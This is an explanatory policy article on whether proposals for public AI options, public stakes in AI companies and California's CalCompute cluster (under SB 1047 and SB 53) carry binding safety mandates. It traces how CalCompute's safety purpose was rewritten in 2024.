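# Safety mandates in proposals for public AI options and national public models

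## What public AI projects are and what counts as a safety mandate

Public AI is artificial intelligence that public bodies pay for, provide or govern, and that the public can use. The term covers AI models, the computers used to train them, and the services people use to access them. *Public AI*, a white paper by Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025) for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, gives the usual motive, which is that a handful of companies control most of the strongest models, along with the chips and cloud platforms behind them.

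Definitions of public AI differ in how much has to be public. *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) requires public bodies to fund, provide and govern a model that anyone can use. Joshua Tan, one of that paper's authors, requires only one of those features in a definition that Diego Burga quotes in an essay for Aspen Digital, a US policy programme. *Policy 101*, by Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir, adopts a definition broad enough to include utility-style regulation of private AI companies. Tan's definition fits the existing projects best, since few of them are fully public.

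Public AI can take several institutional forms. Vincent and colleagues mention a national agency patterned on a health service, library-like bodies that help people use a variety of models, and a public option, which is a public service offered alongside private ones.

None of these definitions includes preventing harm. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) bases public AI on four principles, and the word "safety" appears only in the one about commitments from private companies. So a public model isn't safe by definition. Someone has to add a safety requirement, which can be firm or loose.

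### Training, weights and compute

A modern AI model is mostly a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. As Sieker and colleagues explain it, the model makes a prediction, and a program compares the prediction with the correct answer and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This repeats many times over enormous amounts of data. A model labeled "7B," for example, has seven billion weights.

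The first large run, pretraining, gives the model its general grasp of language and facts. Developers collect text, filter out what they don't want and let the model learn patterns from the rest. This is the most expensive phase, and the resulting base model is not yet fit for users. In the next phase, post-training, developers may show the model examples of good answers, or have people or another AI system rate its answers and reward the better ones. The model learns to follow instructions in this phase, and developers can teach it to refuse some of them. They usually test the model at this stage too, sometimes by trying to provoke bad behaviour.

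Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough hardware can run it without asking its developer. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The developers of a fully open model also publish its training data, code and methods.

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. It comes mainly from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once and that data centres link together by the thousand. Planners may count compute in chips, with one Nvidia H100 as the unit (an "H100-equivalent"), or in the total number of calculations that go into a model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), an AI safety law known as SB 53, uses the second measure. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Running a finished model, called inference, also takes compute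 for as long as people use it.

### The layers of public AI

Sieker and colleagues arrange these ingredients as a stack, with compute at the bottom, followed by data, models, and the applications through which people use the models. They note that Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, adds a separate layer for safeguards. A government can supply one layer and leave the others to companies or universities. New York's Empire AI, for instance, offers computing power to researchers, while the Singapore-backed SEA-LION project builds models for Southeast Asian languages.

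Sieker and colleagues also grade projects on a six-level scale of "publicness". The EU's AI Factories, which are publicly funded supercomputing centres, are at level three. OLMo, a fully open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, reaches only level five because it depends on commercial computers. Spain's Alia gets the top grade because its data, models and machines are public. The scale measures openness, public purpose and public control, so a project can reach the top level without testing a model for dangerous abilities.

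The main cases in the debate over public AI and safety fall on different layers:

- Advocates of a US public option want the upper layers, a publicly provided model and a service through which people can use it.
- CalCompute, California's planned public computing cluster, belongs to the compute layer and exists mostly on paper, since the state left it out of the budget, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026).
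- The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is also mainly a compute project, which pools machines and data for researchers.
- The EU's AI gigafactories are compute again: the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) defines them as large facilities able to handle very large models from development through to use.
- Apertus, Switzerland's fully open model, belongs to the model layer, though *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) credits the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre with a crucial role in its development.

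CalCompute, NAIRR and the gigafactories, then, are places where other people train and run models.

### Safety, security, sovereignty and ethics

Official texts tend to combine several aims in one phrase. The California Legislature wants CalCompute to advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", and EU documents similarly mix security with sovereignty. Four of these aims need to be considered separately, because a project can achieve one and ignore the rest.

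- Safety is the prevention of harm from what a model does or enables. Example: a developer checks whether its model can give expert-level help in making a biological weapon.
- Security is the protection of systems from intrusion. Example: a developer guards unreleased weights against theft by outsiders or its own staff.
- Sovereignty is control of infrastructure and data by a state or the EU, free of foreign jurisdiction. Example: the legal entity that represents an AI gigafactory must have its headquarters in the EU and be under the control of people or organisations established there.
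- Ethics, or rights, concerns fair and lawful treatment of people. Example: a public model meets high standards on privacy, copyright and freedom of expression, as recommended in an OECD-hosted summary of the Bertelsmann white paper, also titled *Public AI*.

Safety and security overlap. Theft of a model's weights is a security failure, and it becomes a safety failure once the thief uses the model to hurt someone. California's law takes roughly this approach, counting unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident" if it results in death or bodily injury.

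Still, a facility can be sovereign and secure without ensuring that the models trained there are safe. Europeans could own a gigafactory outright and keep every intruder out while a customer used it to train a model that helps people make weapons. The EU's definition of a gigafactory uses the word "secure" twice, once for the cloud environments through which users get access and once for support services. Neither use concerns the behaviour of a model trained there.

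### Four questions for any safety clause

A safety commitment is any statement by a project that it will prevent harm from AI. Most such statements are not binding. A safety mandate is narrower and can be identified by asking whom it binds, what that party must do, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach.

Two invented clauses show how the questions work. Here is the first:

> The National AI Programme shall promote artificial intelligence that is safe and that benefits everyone.

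And the second:

> Before the National AI Institute releases a model, it shall test whether the model can give expert-level help in making a biological or chemical weapon, and shall send the results to the Inspectorate. The Institute shall not release a model without the Inspectorate's approval. If it does, the Ministry shall suspend its funding.

| Question | Clause with an aim | Clause with a test |
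|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | A programme, but no particular office or person | The Institute |
| What must that party do? | "Promote" something, by no particular act | Run the test, send the results, wait for approval |
| Who checks? | Nobody | The Inspectorate |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing | The Ministry suspends funding |

The first is a purpose clause, the part of a law that sets out what a programme is for. An official can cite a purpose clause when asking for a safety budget, and a critic can use it to challenge a minister. But it's hard to say what would violate this one. A programme that never tested a model could still claim to promote safe AI, and nobody would have a standard by which to prove otherwise.

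The second clause is a mandate, but it has gaps. It doesn't say whether a trial in three hospitals counts as a release, or whether the Institute must retest a model that it retrains slightly after the Inspectorate approves it. It also doesn't define "expert-level", which would probably cause most of the arguments. The penalty works only as a deterrent, because if the Institute publishes the weights without approval, the Ministry can stop the money but can't recover the copies that people have already downloaded. Without its final sentence, the clause would still contain a precise duty and name a checker, but it would no longer be a mandate in the sense used here, because the Institute could ignore it without penalty.

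SB 53's aim for CalCompute resembles the first invented clause, but its rules for large private developers cover all four questions. They apply to companies that train frontier models (those above the 10^26 threshold) and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

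Even there, the answer to the second question is weaker than it first appears, because the company writes its own plan and defines its own thresholds for dangerous capability. The California Legislature set no level of danger at which release must stop. A clause can satisfy all four questions and still require fairly little, so the content of the duty needs to be read as closely as the penalty.

### Why the layer matters

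A mandate is only useful if the party it binds is able to carry it out, and that depends largely on the layer.

A computing provider can decide who gets time on its machines, ask what they intend to do, attach conditions and cut off a project that breaks them. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends tiered access to public compute, with transparent eligibility criteria and independent review. The aim is to favour projects in the public interest, but the same reviewers could also ask whether a project might produce something dangerous. The provider has no direct control over the model, however. It doesn't choose the training data or design the post-training, and the user can take the weights elsewhere when the run ends. A government that wants safety tests on models trained in its data centre has to require them in the terms of access before the work begins.

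Data suppliers can also influence a model, though less, by leaving material out. Vincent and colleagues give the example of Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator whose developers removed nudity from the training data.

A model developer has the most options. It can filter the data, train the model to refuse certain requests, test for dangerous abilities and withhold the weights if the results are bad. Tan and colleagues point out that developers make critical safety decisions during pretraining and data curation, so much of what could have made the model safer is already fixed by the time the weights are released. A duty that applies only at release can therefore block a bad model, but it comes too late to change how the developer built it. Tan and colleagues also warn that open models are often less safe than closed ones, because adversarial testing and monitoring need steady funding that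 volunteers and poorly funded organisations can't supply. They base this on reasoning about resources rather than on measurement, and a well-funded public laboratory that publishes its weights might avoid the problem.

Whoever runs an AI service can watch for misuse, filter requests and suspend accounts. These controls are much weaker for open-weight models, because a user whom the service turns away can run a private copy. Vincent and colleagues distinguish between monitoring how people use a system and governing how developers create it. They say that public AI emphasizes governing creation, partly because models on private devices are so hard to monitor. They add that any limit on misuse has to respect the principle of public access. This constrains public AI projects because they exist to give more people access, which screening users and withholding weights both restrict.

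A funder can set terms at any layer. Tan and colleagues suggest making public funding conditional on access for auditors. They also want developers to preserve each version of a model, so that auditors know what they are testing, and the body that supplies the infrastructure to be separate from the one under evaluation. This separation may be harder to achieve in a government than in a private market, since a single ministry could pay for the infrastructure, employ the developers and appoint the auditors.

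## The case for a public option and the safety duties its advocates write in

The campaign for a US public option is mostly about who owns the strongest models and who has a say in how they work. Most of the campaign's texts mention safety, usually as one of several benefits that should follow from public control.

The best-known advocates are Bruce Schneier, a security expert who teaches at Harvard, and Nathan Sanders, a researcher affiliated with the university's Berkman Klein Center. Nathan Sanders is not Senator Bernie Sanders, who has a rival plan. In *How Artificial Intelligence Can Aid Democracy*, Schneier, Farrell and Sanders (2023) warned of companies deploying "poorly tested" systems to compete for market share, and proposed an AI that government would develop and every citizen could use. In a *Foreign Policy* essay that year, which the Berkman Klein Center (2023) quotes, Schneier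 and Sanders conceded that the US government is no "perfect beacon of transparency", but thought leaving AI entirely to Silicon Valley was riskier.

### What the advocates want to build

*How public AI can strengthen democracy* (Sanders, Schneier and Eisen, 2024) sets out the most concrete plan, a new federal agency called the Centers for AI Services. The name is modelled on that of the body that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes. The agency would develop and maintain foundation models, large general models that others adapt to particular jobs, and offer them to all US consumers at a reasonable price. It could contract out much of the work. It might run a simple chatbot itself, but would leave specialised products to private firms. The paper bases its estimate of the agency's size on the National Institute of Standards and Technology, with 3,400 staff and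 a budget of $1.65 billion in 2023. That estimate dates from when OpenAI had fewer than 800 employees, and a serious attempt at a frontier model would probably cost a good deal more now.

In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a 2024 paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Sitaraman and Pascal argue that the federal government should own data centres, organise public data, train models and hire the engineers to do it. They consider existing federal programmes too small and too reliant on equipment from the dominant companies. They also propose regulating private AI firms like utilities, for instance by barring a cloud provider from owning a model developer that competes with its customers.

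Other advocates do not commit to one type of institution. The Public AI Network, a group of researchers and policy people, suggests agencies like NASA or CERN and utilities modelled on the BBC or the US Postal Service in *Public AI: Infrastructure for the Common Good* (2024). The paper asks that a public AI be open to everyone, accountable to the public and permanently funded. The Harvard primer *Policy 101*, by Schneier and colleagues, mainly recommends building public alternatives at each layer and recruiting technical experts into government.

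In June 2026 the debate shifted to Senator Sanders's proposal that the public take half of the big AI companies instead of building a competitor to them. His bill, summarized in *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would require companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales to pay a one-time tax of 50% of their equity, in stock. A seven-member commission would hold the shares in a fund worth an estimated $7 trillion and vote them in the public interest. The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

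Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, responded to Senator Bernie Sanders's plan before he introduced the bill. They share his aims but would use separate policies to achieve them, with taxes to spread the wealth and a federal or state public option to change how companies behave. Two months later, Schneier and Sanders (2026) went further in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, proposing to turn the research side of both companies into something like national laboratories and run their data centres as local or regional utilities. This would not be a public option in the usual sense, because the public laboratories would replace the two private ones.

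The broadest proposal is *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, from One Project, a non-profit that promotes economic democracy. The proposal combines public shareholdings with a Global AI Assembly, in which citizens chosen by lot would set rules for all AI companies.

### The argument for public provision

Most of these authors start from market concentration. Sanders and colleagues report that Microsoft, Google and Amazon control about two-thirds of the market for the cloud computing that AI developers use. They expect a repeat of ridesharing, where investors subsidised cheap fares until the competition had gone, and then prices rose. A public provider would give customers an alternative. Sitaraman and Pascal apply the same reasoning to the state as a customer. A government with one supplier has to accept its prices and its owner's politics. Their example is Elon Musk's control of the Starlink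 satellites that Ukraine used in the war.

A simpler argument is about access. Roads and the post are open to everyone, and AI should be too if it becomes as necessary. The Public AI Network would offer essential AI services free or at cost.

Advocates also want public control over how AI is designed. Developers choose the training data and decide what feedback the model gets in post-training and whose interests come first when they try to reduce harm. Sanders and colleagues want a public agency to make those choices under political oversight and with public participation. Vincent and colleagues claim that public AI has an enforceable form of democratic input built in, though they add that this input varies by country and could range from public hearings to a vote. Schneier, in *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, is more cautious, saying that oversight and participation can "in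 principle" guarantee more democratic results than an unregulated market.

The last argument is that a public option would set a baseline of price, quality and ethical practice that private firms would have to match to keep their customers. This only works if the public model is good enough that people might switch to it. Vincent and colleagues admit that a public model that can't compete risks irrelevance, although it might still be useful for research and for training officials. Sanders and Schneier cite Switzerland's Apertus as a public model that could put pressure on companies, but they grant that it doesn't seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on performance.

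The baseline argument has a further problem with safety, which customers can't easily judge. They can see a price, and they soon notice if a chatbot is slow or gives poor answers, but they can't easily see whether its developer tested whether it would help with biological weapons. If the developer didn't, the victims may be people who never used it. So a company that lost customers to a cheaper public model could cut its own price and leave its safety testing unchanged. The Public AI Network seems to allow for this. It expects public developers to work out high standards of safe design, which others could then adopt voluntarily or, if the standards were "mandated", would have to follow, though a mandate would require a regulator.

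### What the texts require on safety

Vincent and colleagues use the strongest wording of the early papers, writing that public AI "must have a mechanism" to limit dangerous uses. They list persuasive misinformation, the creation of dangerous substances and the search for weaknesses in other computer systems. This is more specific than most later work, but they don't say who would run the mechanism or what would happen to an agency without one.

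The Public AI Network calls for "binding and meaningful oversight" but presents the means of achieving it as options. A public regulator "could" provide it, or the work could take place inside public institutions. Public systems "might" include guardrails against tasks that lend themselves to disinformation campaigns, so a government could follow the paper closely without building any.

Sitaraman and Pascal write most about catastrophic risk, but the conditions they attach to public AI concern rights. Because the US government has a history of spying on civil rights leaders and collecting data in bulk, they ask for strict privacy rules and independent oversight. They want the government to be able to test frontier models for safety, but don't propose requiring it to test its own models before release.

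The Centers for AI Services would develop models under "best practices", which Sanders and colleagues don't spell out. They do write that the public should have a say in the licensing of sensitive uses, such as policing and medicine.

Senator Sanders's bill has the most developed institution of these proposals. One of the seven commissioners would represent expertise in AI safety, another would represent public safety, and no more than four could come from one party. All of them would have a mandate to promote "public safety" along with worker welfare, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The commission would work on these goals with the Secretary of Labor, as American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* notes. The mandate to "promote" public safety is only a statement of purpose, though, and it also covers solvency. The bill's summary lists penalties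 for companies that underpay the tax or fail to file the forms, but none for a commission that neglects safety.

| Plan | Who would run it | Safety duty | Who checks, and what follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent and colleagues: publicly accessible models | Any public body | Have a mechanism to limit misuse | Nobody named; nothing stated |
| Sanders and colleagues: Centers for AI Services | A federal agency | Follow "best practices" | Political oversight; nothing stated |
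| Sitaraman and Pascal: federal data centres and models | The federal government | None on testing or release; privacy rules | An independent overseer, unnamed; nothing stated |
| The Public AI Network: public utilities and shared components | Agencies, utilities or other bodies | None fixed; guardrails are optional | Possibly a regulator; nothing stated |
| Schneier and colleagues: public alternatives at each layer | Government | None | Political oversight and public participation; nothing stated |
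| *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*: half of each large AI company | A seven-member commission | Promote public safety, among other goals | Nobody named; no penalty for neglect |
| Schneier and Sanders: nationalised OpenAI and Anthropic | National laboratories and utilities | None beyond a mission to develop AI safely | Congress; nothing stated |
| One Project: Global AI Assembly | Citizens chosen by lot, with a technical body | Obey "red lines" still to be set | The technical body and governments; chip controls, lawsuits, shareholder votes |

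One Project comes closest to a safety mandate. Its rules would bind every AI company. Experts would turn the citizens' red lines into enforceable standards, and governments could enforce them through measures such as restricting the supply of advanced chips. But the duty has no content until an assembly meets, and the plan needs an international body that doesn't exist. The plan is also for governing the industry, and a public model is at most a small part of it.

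The gaps in the other plans do not show indifference to safety, since essays and policy papers do not usually include details such as penalty clauses. Schneier and Sanders also address safety elsewhere, as a matter for general law. Their *How to build AI for democracy* calls for safety regulations that cover AI and robots, and Schneier's *AI can be democracy's ally* (Harvard Kennedy School, 2023) recommends a regulatory agency alongside the public option. Under this arrangement, the public option provides a service and the regulator keeps it safe, which could work well provided that the regulator's powers extend to the public developer too.

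### How public control is supposed to produce safety

Without specific safety duties, the safety of a public model would depend on whether public control itself makes developers more careful. Advocates give several reasons to expect this, but each relies on a premise that could be false.

One safety argument for a public option is that officials answer to the public. Sitaraman and Pascal would for this reason rather have public employees than corporate engineers be the first to discover a model's dangerous and unexpected abilities. In a footnote, they say accountability would likely come through Congress, the press, and political appointees who want to protect the president from trouble. This assumes that overseers learn of a danger before the release and understand it. Suppose an engineer at the agency finds that a new model gives useful advice on making a nerve agent, but a manager with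 a deadline decides the result is a fluke. The appointee and Congress never hear of it, and journalists have nothing to report until somebody uses the model. This kind of accountability mostly comes after the harm. A rule requiring test results to go to an outside body before release would help much more, but the footnote doesn't include one.

The argument from profit is probably the more persuasive one. Companies earn money by releasing products, so they have a reason to cut testing short. Sitaraman and Pascal point to the technology industry's habit of shipping products before thinking through their effects. The Public AI Network expects safety work to be among the first things companies cut when money is short, since some have already laid off their AI ethics teams. Safety research is also what economists call a public good, which they expect markets to undersupply. It benefits everyone,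 including competitors and people who never buy the product, so the company that pays for it gets back only part of its value.

Here the premise is that profit causes the haste and that nothing else would take its place in a public agency. Agencies have their own reasons to hurry, such as a budget to defend or a minister who has announced a launch date. And a public option has one that a research institute doesn't. To discipline private companies it has to offer something their customers might prefer, which means keeping up with them. If OpenAI releases a new model every few months and the Centers for AI Services spends a year testing each of its own, the public model will be safer and out of date, and the companies can ignore it. Advocates want both effects from the same institution, competitive pressure and freedom from competitive pressure, and I have trouble

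 seeing how it could fully deliver both.

The remaining argument for a public model is that outsiders could inspect it. Outside researchers can't examine the internals of companies' proprietary models, and companies now reveal very little about how their systems work. Vincent and colleagues expect a public model to be open to proper study, so that independent scientists could find faults its developers had missed. This would improve safety only if the agency gave skilled outsiders access and acted on what they found. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that for some models transparency may be "in direct tension with safety", since fully explaining how a model works can help people misuse it. They suggest degrees of transparency, with public auditors seeing more than the public.

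Sitaraman and Pascal argue that the government would probably study a superintelligent system in a closed, classified facility, which would help to contain it, and that it has decades of experience in guarding nuclear weapons, disease samples and state secrets. But a classified facility would also keep out most academics and journalists. Inspectors with security clearance could solve part of this problem if Congress gave them the right of entry. The comparison with nuclear weapons is also limited, because a weapons laboratory keeps its dangerous materials inside, whereas a public option exists to give people access to its product. Experience with physical security would help an agency protect the weights of an unreleased model, but not judge whether the model was fit for release.

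Vincent and colleagues describe a less direct route to safety that looks more reliable. Officials learn things from building a model that they would not learn from reading about one, and they can take that knowledge into a regulator. This could improve the safety of private models even if the public one had few users. It depends on the government keeping its experts, who could earn far more at private AI companies.

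### Would a government be more careful?

Governments often want AI quickly. The national security case for public AI rests on competition with China. Sitaraman and Pascal begin from the view that the United States must stay ahead, and they call for a "sprint" to build public systems. When they argue that Washington can do this, their examples include the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and Operation Warp Speed, which produced the Covid-19 vaccines. These crash programmes show that a government can move fast under pressure, but they don't demonstrate the patience that is supposed to be a public institution's advantage.

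According to One Project, the US Department of War designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to remove safety guardrails, and the department accepted nearly identical terms from a competitor. A public laboratory would have had less room to refuse, because it would have answered to the same superiors as the department.

Sitaraman and Pascal reply that safety and speed support each other. They cite Elizabeth Kelly, then head of the US AI Safety Institute, who held that safety creates trust, trust leads to adoption, and adoption leads to innovation. The argument is plausible for faults that users notice, such as a medical chatbot giving wrong doses. It is much weaker for rare misuse, which has little effect on users' trust until it happens because most of them will never see it.

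Voters may also fail to reward precautions whose benefits they cannot see. Suppose six months of extra testing would lower the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. If an official orders the testing, there is a 99% chance that voters see a six-month delay and no disaster, and nobody can tell whether the testing prevented one. There is a 1% chance that the disaster happens anyway and the official takes the blame. An elected politician therefore gains very little by ordering the testing, even though halving the risk of a catastrophe might be worth far more than six months.

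One Project proposes moving such decisions from elected politicians to citizens' assemblies, whose members don't stand for re-election, have no donors, and hear from experts before they decide. It cites Ireland's assemblies on marriage and abortion as successes and points to a poll in which 66% of Americans supported citizen panels that help set rules for AI. Neither the poll nor the Irish assemblies give much evidence of whether a panel would accept a costly delay to prevent something that has never happened.

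A more modest reply is that private companies are no better, since shareholders don't reward invisible precautions either. Sanders and colleagues argue that public funding can carry a project through setbacks that would make a company give up. They admit that a public agency would face "shifting political winds" and insist that nobody can uproot an essential technology every four to eight years, but they offer no mechanism to prevent it. A statutory testing duty would be one, because a new administration could drop it only by persuading Congress to repeal it or by breaking the law.

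### The state as owner and regulator

The last objection is that a state with a financial interest in AI may regulate it less. This became pressing in 2026 because public shareholdings had support on both the left and the right. The Trump administration had already taken a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel, and OpenAI had suggested contributing about 5% of its equity to a public fund (GeekWire, 2026).

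In *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different*, Angela Huyue Zhang (2026), a law professor at the University of Southern California, objects that a government with a stake in an AI laboratory has a conflict of interest and "may think twice" before it intervenes against the company, on safety as well as on competition or content. She adds that such a company might become too big to fail. A safety rule that delays a product lowers the company's expected earnings and so its share price. If the state owns shares, the officials who would have to impose the rule know that it would cost the treasury money.

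Senator Sanders's plan would extend this interest to voters. His fund would pay out 5% of its market value each year, enough at mid-2026 valuations for a payment of more than $1,000 to everyone in the country. If the money were paid in cash, a safety measure that cut the value of the AI companies by a fifth would reduce each person's annual payment by about $200, from about $1,000 to about $800. Accountability to voters, which was supposed to make public control safer, would then discourage politicians from proposing the measure.

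Brad Stone, the editor of Bloomberg Businessweek, suggests that AI executives may be so ready to offer stock because they expect lawmakers to be gentler as a result, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit*. Sanders and Schneier make a similar guess about the industry's motives.

The argument is stronger than the evidence for it. Zhang gives no case in which a state with a stake in an AI company went easy on it over safety. Sanders and Schneier cite Norway's sovereign wealth fund, whose holdings in oil companies don't seem to have made those companies greener, and American public pension funds, where the duty to earn returns takes priority over other aims. But both are minority shareholders, and an investor with a few per cent of the votes couldn't redirect an oil company if it wanted to. The senator's commission would hold half of each AI company.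 These examples are better evidence of the weakness of small owners than of what a large one would do.

Zhang writes that China's state-backed AI fund was reportedly close to investing in DeepSeek, a leading developer. She reads the investment as a way to align the company's models with Chinese-made chips and the rest of the domestic supply chain. If she is right, a state can use a stake to steer a company. The aim here was self-sufficiency, and a government that wanted safer models would have to choose to use its influence for that instead.

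In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a release from Sanders's Senate office, the senator says that Americans need the ability to slow AI down, and the fund's commission could use its votes to block harmful decisions. Board votes cover decisions that a regulator may never hear about, such as a plan to shorten testing. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of public stakes overlook their civic benefits. The bill also offers some protection against conflicts of interest. It bars the use of the fund's money for bailouts and sets strict conflict-of-interest standards for commissioners, which could stop them from trading in AI shares. But those standards don't address the conflict facing Congress and the president, who write and enforce safety law and would have the fund's dividend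 to defend.

Libertarian critics fear the reverse, that ownership would give the state too much control. The Cato Institute (2026) sees both the Sanders and the Trump approaches as means to such control. The two worries are compatible, because a government could interfere in a company for political reasons and still spare it an expensive safety rule.

A public option avoids part of this conflict, which is largely why Sanders and Schneier prefer it. An agency that builds its own model has no share price to protect, and the treasury loses nothing when a regulator slows down a private competitor. If anything, the government would be tempted to write rules that hamper the competition. But it does have a conflict when it regulates its own model. A fine would move money from one government account to another, and an order to withdraw the model would embarrass the administration that launched it.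 The United States had a similar problem with nuclear power, which the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated until Congress split the two jobs in 1974.

Nationalisation would make the problem worse. If the government took over OpenAI and Anthropic, as Schneier and Sanders propose if markets reject the two companies, it would own two of the leading laboratories, pay their staff and set the limits on what they could release. Schneier and Sanders rely on Congress for oversight, but Congress would also approve the budget. The proposal for the smaller Centers for AI Services has the same gap, since it names no outside body with the power to stop the Centers from releasing a model.

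## California's CalCompute and the safety purpose in its statute

Federal public option plans have not been enacted, but California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, provides for the CalCompute cluster. CalCompute first appeared in a 2024 bill that Newsom vetoed. Legislators had rewritten the cluster's safety purpose before that bill reached him.

### A cluster for safety research

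State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the earlier bill, SB 1047, on 7 February 2024. Most of it concerned private developers of very large models, who would have had to check those models for dangerous abilities. In a short section near the end, the first version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) would have required the state's Department of Technology to commission consultants to create the CalCompute cluster. The cluster's "primary focus" would be research into the "safe and secure deployment" of large AI models, together with equitable innovation.

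The bill didn't define safe and secure deployment. A typical project might take an open-weight model and measure how much it would cost someone to train away its refusals, which requires a lot of GPUs.

The consultants' plan also had to cover seven topics. Most were practical, such as partnerships, the technology workforce and the computing power available to the state in an emergency. One was a process for evaluating appropriate uses of the cluster and their effects, including "mitigating downstream harms in deployment". For example, if a start-up used CalCompute to train a model that diagnoses skin cancer and then sold it to clinics, someone would have had to ask what happens when the model misses a tumour and what the start-up would do about it.

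This version lasted for about six months. In June, *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, listed the study of safe and secure deployment first among the cluster's objectives. The text of 3 July, the California Legislature's *CA SB1047*, still had both the primary focus and the item on downstream harms. The only change to the cluster's section was in the list of consultants, where "public universities" became "universities".

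### The rewriting of August 2024

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), dropped both safety provisions. The Assembly passed it on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to it the next day. The bill replaced the consultants with a consortium, which would design a framework for a cluster to advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". The consortium had to pursue this goal, at a minimum, by fostering research and innovation that benefits the public and by widening access to computing.

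The change was made on 19 or 22 August, more likely the 19th. Those were the only dates after 3 July on which the Assembly amended the bill, according to the action history on FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking site. The 19 August amendments followed a committee vote four days earlier and reorganised much of the bill. They removed a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and moved some of its functions to the Government Operations Agency, as reported in Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). The new consortium would also sit in that agency.

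SB 53 later took over the August wording almost unchanged.

| | SB 1047, February to July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | SB 53 as enacted, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Consultants to the Department of Technology | A 14-member consortium | A 14-member consortium, which dissolves once it has reported |
| Task | Create the cluster | Design a framework for creating it | Design a framework for creating it |
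| Purpose | Research into safe and secure deployment; equitable innovation | AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" | The August wording |
| Required means | None stated | Research that benefits the public; wider access | The August wording |
| Rules on use | A process for choosing projects, and one for evaluating uses and mitigating downstream harms | A process for choosing users and projects | A process for choosing users and projects |
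| Reports to the Legislature | Every year | Once, by 1 January 2026 | Once, by 1 January 2027 |
| Preferred home | None stated | University of California | University of California |
| Condition | Money in a budget act | Money in a budget act | Money in a budget act or other measure |

The early text specified a use for the machines, which can be measured. If CalCompute had devoted 3% of its running time to safety research, a legislator could have cited that figure and asked how it amounted to a primary focus. Under the August text, the same figure would prove very little, because "safe" describes the AI that the cluster is supposed to advance, and the operator could reply that the other 97% also went to safe AI.

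The early text was weaker than it looks, though, because its primary focus covered equitable innovation as well as safety. An operator could have given nearly all the computing time to start-ups and claimed to be fostering equitable innovation. The new wording also covers the development of AI, not just its deployment. But it has no equivalent of the process for evaluating downstream harms, which was the only part of the original section that would have made anyone examine a particular project for danger.

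### No recorded reason

The committee analyses don't explain the change. The Assembly committee's analysis predates the change by two months and records only one commitment from Wiener about CalCompute, which was to move the cluster from the Department of Technology to the state's university system. The next spring, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025) described the new purpose without mentioning the earlier one.

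The same document includes a statement from Wiener that CalCompute "will conduct research into the safe and secure deployment" of large models. This wording dates from February 2024 and had been out of the text for more than seven months. Other official summaries also overstated CalCompute's safety role. An analysis from the California Legislature (2025) that September described a cluster to support "AI research and safety testing", and another California Legislature (2025) analysis described a platform for "safe and equitable AI research". The law has no provision for safety testing on CalCompute, though some members may have voted for the bill believing that it did.

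The move to the university may be part of the explanation. A university cluster would probably serve climate scientists and biologists as well as AI researchers, so a rule putting AI deployment research first would have been awkward. Cost may be another reason, since a plan is much cheaper to fund than a cluster, but both explanations are guesses.

### What supporters and critics say

Supporters had mostly presented the cluster as a way to widen access, even while the safety wording was in the bill. In *Landmark CA legislation would create ‘public cloud’ allowing equitable AI access* (2024), Economic Security California Action, an advocacy group that co-sponsored both bills, argued that people with good ideas in science or medicine can't afford the computing they need and that a few corporations dominate the market. Teri Olle, the group's director, came closest to a safety argument when she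 said that AI developed for the public would be a "safeguard" against abuses of corporate power. The release also discussed safety testing, but as a duty for companies under a separate part of the bill. When the Senate passed SB 1047 in May, the group again stressed technology that serves the public and not only a few companies' profits (Economic Security California Action, 2024).

The Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2024 staff analysis, *SB 1047*, similarly described the cluster as a means to "equitable participation" in responsible AI.

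Wiener added that broad participation would help "align" large AI systems with the values and needs of Californian communities. AI researchers normally use that word to mean getting a model to do what its developers intend, but Wiener seems to have meant something closer to representation. If a community group trains a model to explain benefit forms in Hmong, it will probably suit its users better than a company's model would. That has almost no bearing on whether a larger model that someone else trains on the same machines could help with a cyberattack.

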